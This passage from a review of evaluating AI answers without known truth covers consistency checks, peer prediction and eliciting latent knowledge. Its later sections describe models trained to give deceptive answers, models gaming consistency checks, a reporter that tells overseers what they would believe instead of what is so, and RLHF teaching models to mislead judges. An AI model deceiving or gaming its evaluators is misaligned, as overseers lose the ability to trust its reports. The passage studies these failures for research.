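The two methods that removed every violation either barely improved accuracy or reduced it. The trained model was about as accurate without the inconsistency penalty, but it lost most of its advantage when it could not read the reasoning. Its improvement therefore seems to come mainly from weighing the evidence again, with consistency adding little. Averaging ten separate forecasts per question, without using related questions, produced a gain not significantly different from the trained model's.

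A developer may still want consistent forecasts, because people can't easily act on numbers that contradict each other. But Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to do well on consistency checks without forecasting any better, so an evaluator can't assume that a model trained to pass them has become more accurate.

### Forecasts for 2028 and later

Consistency checks don't require known outcomes, so an evaluator can immediately apply them to forecasts of distant events. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions with a 2028 deadline, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union, and made 3,000 groups of related questions from them. Nobody can grade forecasts on the full set for accuracy yet. On the consistency checks, GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional ones, but only 7% of the consequence checks.

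The set contains no answers, so a model accidentally trained on it can't memorise them. A developer could still train a model to pass these particular checks, and Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret in a future version.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the 2028 questions to test a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training it to forecast events reported in the news. The training rewarded accuracy, not consistency, and improved the model's forecasts on separate questions with known outcomes. On the 2028 set, the average guaranteed profit fell 15%. Violations of the "and" check fell 75%, but violations of the negation check rose 46%. An evaluator using only the negation check would have thought that training made the model worse.

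Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a share's return on a single trading day two, five or ten years later. The guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar at all three horizons, compared with 0.2 cents for the next day. The calculation is equally valid for any date. But nobody can test whether more consistent models are also more accurate ten years ahead until those days arrive, and nobody can ever test this for the village meeting.

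### When a model repeats itself

Researchers also call a model consistent if it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Such a model's answers to different questions can still contradict one another. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability in all five repetitions for 95% of the questions, yet its answers to different questions still allowed guaranteed profits. Averaging the repetitions helped only a little because there was little random variation to remove.

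Repeated answers can nevertheless help to expose inventions. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, asks a model for several responses and treats claims that do not recur as possibly false, as Vardi and Sedoc explain in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026). A model that is making up a date may give a different one each time. *Semantic entropy*, another method from 2023, first groups answers that mean the same thing and then measures how widely they are spread. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

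−(sum over groups of pᵢ × ln pᵢ).

Suppose seven of ten answers date an event to 1612 and three to 1621. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61. If all ten give 1612, the entropy is zero, even if the event took place in 1621. Both methods therefore miss any error that the model repeats in every answer.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) try to unsettle such answers by putting an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the question. For example, they remark that an artist might release an EP (a short record) in any year of their career, then ask which one the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They collect 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measure how much the two sets differ. The added sentences should hardly affect a model that knows the answer.

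They compared this measure with three others on the factual questions in SimpleQA Verified and averaged the results over 16 models. The figures show how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one, so 50% is chance.

| Measure | Correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|
| Stability when irrelevant sentences are added | 82% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 79% |
| Agreement between paraphrased questions | 77% |
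| The model's stated confidence | 49% |

Adding irrelevant sentences worked slightly better than plain repetition. On high-school statistics questions, the two measures reached only 60% and 58%. The models gave stable but wrong answers to many of those questions, which Wu and colleagues attribute to shared misconceptions. They acknowledge that "a model can be consistent and still wrong". If a model has read the same false attendance figure in every guidebook, adding a remark about village life is unlikely to change its answer.

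### Validity tests for recommendations and valuations

Stability is also a common test for answers with no agreed correct version, such as recommendations. Vardi and Sedoc have a model choose between two options and then repeat the choice under four increasingly demanding conditions. They ask the same question again, reorder or reword it, add details that make the situation more specific, and move to a broader or related situation. They assign a recommendation to a higher category if it stays the same under more of these conditions.

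They tested the categories on 40 choices that experts had sorted in advance by how widely a recommendation should hold. For five of the six models, the assigned categories followed the experts' order with statistical significance. On another 100 choices, people also tended to agree more about recommendations in higher categories. But a recommendation that stays the same through every change is not necessarily good, because a model could reach the highest category by always choosing the more cautious option, without considering the details.

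Economists have long judged answers that they can't compare with a known truth. In *stated-preference* surveys, they ask people how much they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) proposes using these surveys' validity tests to evaluate language models. Some tests check whether answers change as economic theory predicts, whether different ways of asking give similar results, and whether answers stay the same when the question is repeated. Others compare stated values with real payments, and these are hard to apply to a model because it never pays.

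Alexander and Kling tried the approach on six models using a published survey about water quality in American river basins. Each model advised a four-person household on whether to vote for a cleaner-water policy, given an annual tax for five years. There were nine policies, ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 and three household incomes, and each model voted ten times on every combination, for a total of 16,200 votes. The researchers took a policy's value to be the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were "yes". They then tested several predictions:

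- support should fall as the tax rises;
- a policy that includes everything in another policy and more should be worth at least as much;
- cleaning the household's own watershed should be worth more than cleaning a distant one;
- cleaning a whole region that includes the household's watershed should be worth at least as much as cleaning that watershed alone;
- a richer household should be willing to pay more.

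Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the most basic test. For a household earning $75,000 a year, it voted "yes" on the watershed policies all 600 times, even when they cost $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted "yes" 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o sometimes valued the whole region less than the local watershed inside it. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of these predictions that the researchers could score. They could not score some comparisons because both values were above $3,000.

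The newest models' valuations were nonetheless far higher than those of the people in the original survey. At an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times the human means, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. For a one-level improvement in the local watershed, their estimates were $1,155 and $1,623 a year, compared with $316 for people. The models' valuations also rose much faster with income than people's usually do.

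These differences are not factual errors, because the survey asks what cleaner water is worth to a household and Alexander and Kling assume no correct answer. The human means are another set of valuations to compare with. Alexander and Kling note that a model could pass by applying a simple rule, such as spending a fixed share of income on clean water and less on distant rivers. Most of the predictions also concern which of two values should be larger, so a model that doubled all its valuations would still satisfy them.

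Similar tests of factual estimates would have the same limitation, but some of the estimates that passed would be wrong. Suppose one model estimates that a mask mandate would have prevented 60,000 deaths if it had started in March 2020 and 50,000 if it had started in April, while another model estimates 6,000 and 5,000. Both sets of estimates agree with the prediction that an earlier mandate would have saved more lives, but they can't both be right if there is a fact about how many deaths each mandate would have prevented.

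## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

A consistency check compares a model's answers with one another, so it misses errors the model makes consistently. An evaluator can also put the same question to several people or models and compare their answers. *Peer prediction* scores an answer by how well it predicts what others say, or by how much it helps someone else predict what they say. Surrogate scoring uses agreement only to estimate graders' error rates, but most of these methods treat the other answers as the standard. Their designers try to make honesty the highest-scoring strategy, but the highest-scoring answers can still be false.

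### From a beauty contest to a truth serum

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average choice of all entrants. To win, a reader should pick the faces that others will pick, and the others are reasoning the same way. Paying people to agree with one another creates the same incentive, which is why the picture labeller in Lehmann's example writes "lynx" despite recognising an Iberian lynx.

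In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way around this, called *Bayesian truth serum*. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. An answer then scores

ln(share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted for it),

where the average is a geometric one. An answer scores well if it is more common than people expected, even if most people reject it.

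Suppose 100 historians are asked whether more than 40 people attended the meeting. Forty say "yes" and predict that 35% of the group will say "yes". Sixty say "no" and predict that 20% will say "yes". The geometric averages of their predictions are 25% for "yes" and 73.6% for "no", so "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and "no" scores ln(0.60/0.736) = −0.20. A second part of the score rewards historians for accurately predicting the share of the group that gives each answer.

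Honest answers tend to score higher because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A historian who has found reasons to say "yes" expects that some colleagues have found them too, and so expects "yes" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. The argument assumes a large group, honest answers from everyone else, and a *common prior*, meaning that all the historians would expect the same things given the same evidence.

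The serum can identify a correct answer that most people get wrong. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg expect others to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more common than people predict on average. But this requires an informed minority, and there is none if all the historians have read only the same mistaken guidebook.

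*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum to train language models out of telling users what they want to hear.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger and colleagues use a simpler rule and rely on choosing forecasters carefully. They recruit people with strong track records, divide them into two panels that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster for coming close to the other panel's median. An evaluator can therefore grade forecasts about 2100, or about a mandate that no government issued, as soon as both panels have finished. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later used the method for long-range forecasts.

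Karger and colleagues illustrate the main danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. An answer of 0 takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. Each forecaster wins a prize only if all three give the same answer. If they all say 0, all say 100 million or all say 500 million, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, which makes each of these outcomes an *equilibrium*.

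Four assumptions leave only the high-effort equilibrium:

- Anna always does the serious modelling.
- Bob and Charlie know that at least one such forecaster is taking part, even if they don't know who it is.
- The expected prize is large enough to justify the work.
- Everyone expects that people who do the serious modelling will reach the same answer.

Under these assumptions, the scoring selects the answer that careful people reach, and that answer is true only if careful people tend to be right. The paper's mathematical model assumes they do by giving each forecaster a private estimate whose errors average to zero. If every estimate were 100 million too low, the forecasts would be just as close to one another and would earn the same prizes.

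Forecasters might also hold back what they know. Someone who has read an untranslated article that the other panel has probably missed can expect a better score by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues argue that large panels reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other panel has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They also suggest keeping panel membership anonymous to discourage collusion between friends on different panels.

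### A test on questions with answers

In one study, Karger and colleagues tried the method on questions whose answers they could check. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in New York. For each quantity, participants gave a best guess and four other points of a probability distribution.

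The researchers randomly assigned these people to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the real outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group had a lottery for the same prizes. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

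| Group | People | Error of the best guess | Error of the full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The reciprocal and Brier groups did not differ significantly on best guesses (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group on the full distribution (p = 0.03). The reciprocal group spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 for the control group, which suggests that the incentive produced some extra effort.

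The 17 superforecasters on the reference panel were competing for prizes for accuracy on the real outcomes, so the reciprocal group was predicting people who had a direct reason to get those outcomes right. The group's instructions, however, said that the superforecasters' own scores would depend on matching one another. The experiment did not test questions that nobody can resolve, where an organiser can't reward the reference panel for accuracy and both panels can only try to predict each other.

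### Forecasts of COVID-19 policies

An earlier study in the same paper did test it. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies, and how many would die without them. They had to assume that the government imposed each policy immediately. Otherwise a forecaster might treat a mask mandate as a sign that the epidemic was getting worse and predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

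The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected the largest effect from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020. Karger and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the estimates are stable. But both teams drew on published epidemiological models and the news, so an error in those sources could have biased both teams' estimates in the same direction.

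The forecasts of deaths without any new policy were the only ones that anyone could later check, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the country reported almost 379,000. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and forecasters typically gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These errors make it likely that the forecasters underestimated how many deaths a successful policy could prevent, though they don't prove that the policy estimates were wrong.

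Later studies partly supported the ranking. Research on European regions also found that bans on large gatherings did relatively little, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools. Several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, though the forecasters had ranked them as the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues note that the order they asked about was considerably stricter than many actual U.S. requirements and recommendations.

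In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported answers that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. A common reason was that they used their own team's median to predict the other team's, even if they thought their own team's median was inaccurate. This is the behaviour Keynes described, though on a modest scale.

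### Markets that resolve themselves

A *self-resolving prediction market* also pays people for matching another forecast, but that forecast comes from someone who has seen more evidence. In the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast is then used for scoring in place of the outcome.

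If a participant moves the market's probability from a to b and the last forecast is r, the participant receives

r ln(b/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

Suppose a participant raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7. If the last forecast is 0.8, the payment is 0.8 ln(1.4) + 0.2 ln(0.6) = 0.17. If the last forecast is 0.4, the participant loses 0.17. A participant who repeats the previous forecast receives nothing.

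The final few participants get a flat fee instead. Without this gap between a participant and the person whose forecast decides the payment, the participant could profit by misleading that person, because two people who agree on 95% earn more than two who agree on 60%. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by exaggerating if enough people with independent evidence come in between, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but it pays nothing.

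The proof assumes that all participants are rational, share a common prior and have private evidence that is independent of the others' evidence once the truth is fixed. Ordinary prediction markets need similar assumptions to guarantee honesty, but they eventually pay according to what happened. In a self-resolving market on the village claim, ten people who had read the same guidebook would add no more evidence than one, and the last forecast would reflect only what was in the guidebook. Srinivasan and colleagues did not run such a market and call for experiments.

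### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model called the *expert*, which can be much smaller, tries to predict one of the answers. The score of an answer A, when the expert is predicting another model's answer B, is

ln Pr(B given A) − ln Pr(B).

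Suppose the expert initially gives B a probability of 0.2. If seeing A raises this to 0.5, A scores ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If seeing A lowers it to 0.1, A scores ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69. Each answer's final score combines its results across all the other answers and all the experts.

The researchers show the expert three earlier questions with the answers of two "students", Alice and Bob. They then give it the new question and Alice's answer, and calculate how likely it would be to write Bob's answer word for word. They repeat the calculation without Alice's answers, and the score is the difference between the two results. Since most responses are between 300 and 1,000 words long, the score depends much more on the reasoning than on the final answer.

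Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about the incentives. The first assumes that all models and experts share the same beliefs about how everyone's honest answers relate to one another. Under that assumption, it is an equilibrium for every model to answer honestly and every expert to report honest probabilities, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. When everyone is honest, a model's expected score measures how much information its answer carries about the others' answers (their *mutual information*). Changing an answer by a fixed rule, such as replacing every "yes" with "no", can't increase that information.

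If every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the experts knew this, the scores would stay the same. So the theorem shows that honesty is one of the best equilibria, but not always the only best one.

The second theorem allows the models to have different beliefs, on three conditions:

- Each participant's and each expert's beliefs are an independent draw from the same population of possible beliefs.
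- There are limits on how much those beliefs can differ (L₀) and on how strongly one answer can indicate another (I₀).
- The numbers of participants and of experts are both at least (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ), where |A| is the number of possible answers.

With probability at least 1 − δ, no participant can then gain more than ε by being dishonest. The formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts if I₀ and L₀ are both 1, there are four possible answers, ε is 0.1, and δ is 0.05. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert. A smaller pool may still work, but only experiments can show whether it does.

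### Training results and comparison with model judges

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions on subjects from mathematics to law, and set aside the answer keys. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour), to give deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on scores from a *model judge*, a language model that rates answers directly, restored less accuracy, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

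The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can repair a model trained to deceive, but not that it can make an ordinary one more accurate.

Qiu and colleagues also compared how well the two methods tell honest answers from deceptive ones. They ran several copies of a model, instructing some to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, the judge's ratings were worse than random guesses. Peer prediction still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert, and generally worked better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it sees because it can't work out the answer itself, so a helpful answer improves its predictions more and a misleading one harms them more.

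The results are worse for judging whether an answer is correct. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for grading models of different sizes.

| Size of the grading model | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
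| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Judges with at least 1 billion parameters do better. With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower peer prediction scores than incorrect ones. All the correlations between scores and correctness are low, partly because correctness has only two values. When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores and accuracy within each subject area before comparing them, the correlation was 0.50 overall and about 0.8 in mathematics and biology. It was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, a subject closer than mathematics to claims about village meetings and senators.

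The method's reliability also depends on which models take part. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the four participants were deceptive. With a smaller expert, honest answers usually scored higher even then. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover groups of models that coordinate their deception.

### Peer elicitation games

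In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model answers questions and several others, the graders, label each answer "correct" or "incorrect". Each grader's reward depends on how its labels relate to those of the other graders, and it adjusts its labelling over several rounds to increase its reward. The majority label then serves in place of an answer key.

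To calculate the reward for two graders, the program splits the answers into two batches. For each batch, it counts how often both graders said "correct" (a), how often both said "incorrect" (d), and how often they differed in each direction (b and c). It then computes ad − bc for each batch and multiplies the two results. If a and d are both 4 and b and c are both 1 in each batch of ten answers, each batch gives 16 − 1 = 15, so the reward is 225. If both graders call every answer "correct", a is 10 and the other counts are 0, so the reward is zero even though the graders always agree.

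Chen and colleagues tested the game with three graders of about 7 billion parameters each. Majority votes reached 87.0% on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. On the general knowledge test MMLU, the figures were 70.7% and 60.0%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, the game raised accuracy from 18.1% to 22.5%, which is below the 25% expected from blind guessing.

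The proof that honesty is each grader's best strategy assumes that the graders' judgements are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that the models run separately and can't see one another's work. But their errors still won't be independent if the models learned the same mistake during training.

### When everyone believes the same falsehood

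Both theorems by Qiu and colleagues define honesty as reporting one's own answer. Neither assumes that this answer is likely to be true, so a group of honest models can score well while being wrong.

Suppose a guidebook says, for each of many villages, whether more than 40 people attended the village meeting in 1612. It says "yes" for half of them. The guidebook's author made up the entries, so only half are right. Several models learned the entries, and each model independently repeats the guidebook's answer 90% of the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise. The models sincerely believe their answers.

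Two of these models agree when both repeat the guidebook or both depart from it, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An expert who knows this gives any answer a probability of 0.5 before seeing another model's answer, and raises it to 0.82 if the other model gives the same answer. A model therefore scores ln(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 when it agrees with another and ln(0.18/0.5) = −1.02 when it does not, for an average of 0.22.

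A model that gave the true attendance for every village would match the guidebook only half the time, so its answers would not help predict the other models' answers.

| Model | True answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the invented guidebook 90% of the time | 50% | 0.22 |
| Knows the truth, and the expert has learned that its answers don't help | 100% | 0 |
| Knows the truth, and the expert treats it like the others | 100% | −0.26 |

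The calculation of 0.22 doesn't use the guidebook's accuracy, so the models would get the same score whether the guidebook were right about every village or wrong about every one. If the well-informed model had also read the guidebook, it could raise its score by repeating the false entries.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model has an advantage, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A long answer might explain that the guidebook's answer is "yes" but the clerk's list has only 30 names. This would help the expert predict the other models' answers, so a true answer could score well. But the model would get the credit for mentioning the guidebook, whether or not it went on to reject the entry.

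### How often models share errors

In the example, the models make the same mistakes because they learned from the same book. Real models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If two models picked wrong options at random, they would pick the same one a third of the time. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they picked the same option 97% of the time. Models from the same company tended to agree more on errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

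*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often did not select it.

Leading models also disagree often. In July 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, reported how five models with web search rated 1,000 user-submitted claims on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Their ratings differed on 63% of the 997 claims with usable answers. The ratings were at least two steps apart on 23% of the claims and ranged from "true" to "false" on 34 claims.

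Each of those 34 contradictions must involve an error. Smaller differences are weaker evidence of error, since models may draw the line between "true" and "mostly true" in different places. Lenz had no correct labels and states that it does not treat the majority as the truth, so the study can't show how often the models were wrong on the 37% of claims where all five agreed.

Web search also gives models a new way to share mistakes. Lenz tried to keep its website out of the search results, but the site still appeared among the sources in 39 of about 5,000 answers. In 10 of these, the model had found Lenz's published verdict on the claim it was judging.

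### Whether a diverse pool solves the problem

Defenders of peer prediction can reply that evaluators should use a large and varied pool, but a larger sample does not correct an error that is common in the whole population. Chen and colleagues choose graders built on different base models, and the second theorem by Qiu and colleagues relies on a large sample of beliefs to ensure that honesty is rewarded. If nine in ten available models learned from the same false guidebook, though, a bigger pool will just reflect that proportion more precisely.

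Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much variety helps. If two models each accept a share e₀ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

e₀² + ρ × e₀(1 − e₀).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. Both accept 9.8% if the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% if it is 0.26. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers the figure further, to 6.8%.

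Gorbett and colleagues judged claims for 15 models with openly available weights, using both the models' written answers and *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the correlation again fell. The individual models' error rates mattered more than their families.

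With written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Gorbett and colleagues could detect some of these shared errors without an answer key by also asking about the opposite claim. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, this method can't distinguish their answers from correct ones. Models that had learned a false attendance figure would make this kind of error.

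Each added model therefore contributes less evidence than an independent source would. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. An evaluator might get more independent answers by giving the models different evidence, such as separate archives, than by asking more models that learned from the same text. Checking the village claim this way would require a second source that survived the fire.

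## Judges' approval and models' beliefs as substitutes for truth

An evaluator can show a judge, either a person or another model, a single answer and ask whether it is right, rather than comparing many answers. If the judge can't check the claim, approval depends on how convincing the answer is. Some researchers therefore grade honesty instead, by testing whether a model's answer matches its beliefs. Neither method ensures that the answer is true, since a judge can be convinced by a lie and a model's beliefs can be wrong.

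### Convincing, honest and true statements

Suppose a model writes that the senator privately expected to lose the election.

- The statement is *convincing* if the judge marks it as true after reading it and any evidence the judge has.
- It is *honest* if it matches what the model believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable, given what it has observed.
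- It is *true* if the senator thought defeat more likely than victory.

The three properties can come apart in six ways.

| Convincing | Honest | True | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | An aide wrongly told reporters that the senator had given up, and both the model and the judge read the reports. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model thinks the senator was confident but writes what the judge hopes to hear, which happens to be right. |
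| Yes | No | No | The model rightly thinks the senator was confident, but invents a gloomy quotation that the judge accepts. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The model infers the senator's mood from dozens of small signs, and the judge rejects the claim because no newspaper reported it. |
| No | Yes | No | The model misreads the same signs, and the judge again finds no source. |
| No | No | Yes | The model thinks the senator was confident and invents a quotation. The judge spots the invention, but the senator did expect to lose. |

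Under this definition, a model that assigns a 51% probability to the senator being pessimistic is honest if it answers "yes" without qualification, so a test of honesty doesn't replace a test of calibration.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and true answers are the same for a sufficiently capable model that is in a position to guess correctly. Nobody is in that position with the village meeting, but astronomers roughly were with Neptune, whose existence they inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before anyone identified it through a telescope in 1846.

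### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may know things that its judges can't see. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how developers could train such a model to say what it knows. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake without changing the picture. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the diamond would be gone.

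The developers add a *reporter*, which draws on the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on questions whose answers people know. The difficulty arises as follows:

1. The predictor's calculations contain information about events that people can't see on camera.
2. People can label answers reliably only in situations they understand, such as a clumsy theft in full view.
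3. One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, puts the predictor's information into words. It answers correctly in these situations.
4. Another, the *human simulator*, works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer. It is also correct in these situations, because the person would be.
5. Training on the labels rewards only the answers, and both reporters give the same ones, so the labels favour neither.
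6. In a situation that would fool a person, the direct translator says that the diamond is gone and the human simulator says that it is safe.

High accuracy on the labelled questions is therefore no evidence about which reporter the developers have built. Suppose they train a model on claims about politicians whose diaries were later published. A model that reports its own conclusions and a model that predicts what a well-informed reader would think will both give the diary's answer. If a politician left no diary, the second model will repeat what a newspaper reader would conclude.

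Mistakes in the labels make things worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so gets a better training score than the direct translator. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that a model can learn, every model that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator. They also prove that a training method with no preference among equally capable models may produce the imitator even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, if the evaluator would make some elsewhere. The proof establishes that this risk exists but doesn't measure its size. It also assumes that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, which avoids a further difficulty that Christiano and colleagues consider central.

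Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs that together strongly suggest a model knows an answer. The fact should have observable effects, and the model should make better predictions because some part of its calculation tracks the fact. The senator's expectations could meet this standard, since they may have affected speeches, spending and bookings that the model learned to predict. The number of villagers at the 1612 meeting almost certainly doesn't meet it. If that number had no effect on any text, tracking it could not have improved the model's predictions, and the model has no hidden knowledge of it to elicit.

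### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a case in which it would produce a bad reporter. The case has to be possible, but it need not be likely. They found a counterexample to each of these remedies:

| Remedy | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A person runs the building, tries to fool other people, and labels the results | The operator knows about tricks that observers miss | The reporter simulates an ideal observer who checks for every trick a person could think of |
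| AI assistants improve people's understanding | Better-informed people can label harder cases | Training may discover things more cheaply than any process people can follow, so people fall behind |
| People adopt whatever picture of the world gives the best predictions | They would then know what the predictor knows | The best picture may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber" |
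| Penalise complex reporters | Simulating a person requires a whole model of human thinking | Translating from a very large predictor may be even more complex |
| Penalise slow reporters | The direct translator can reuse the predictor's work | Simulating a person may be quick on the training questions |
| Penalise reliance on the last stages of the prediction | The human simulator needs the finished video | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what will happen |
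| Penalise reporters that would work with many predictors | The human simulator needs only the video, so it works with almost any predictor | A human simulator can recognise one particular predictor and talk nonsense with all others |
| Penalise inconsistency between similar situations | The human simulator mentions tampering only when people can see it | The reporter learns to look consistent |

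In the counterexample about the last stages of the prediction, a careful thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, the theft may or may not happen, but it is already certain that no viewer would notice it. A reporter that was rewarded during training for answering early can stop at that point and say that the diamond is safe.

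Consistency tests fail here for much the same reason as in forecasting. Christiano and colleagues argue that if consistency checks could catch every false story, the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, and they doubt that this is possible. They are less sure that a consistent false story would be easy to produce, and leave open the possibility that a good test could make honesty the easiest strategy. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution exists for even the worst case.

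*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a newer remedy. Developers train the model under oversight of varying quality, telling it each time how good the oversight is, and then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But no ideal evaluator labelled any of the training answers, so the model has to extrapolate. It could learn to tell the truth, or to give answers that would satisfy a very attentive person who still sees only the video.

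### Training a model to win approval

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a *reward model* to predict those ratings, and train the language model to score well with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to spot. It used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

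In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to judge each response. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers had reliable answers for both tasks, so they could measure how often the judges accepted a wrong answer or a faulty program.

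| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
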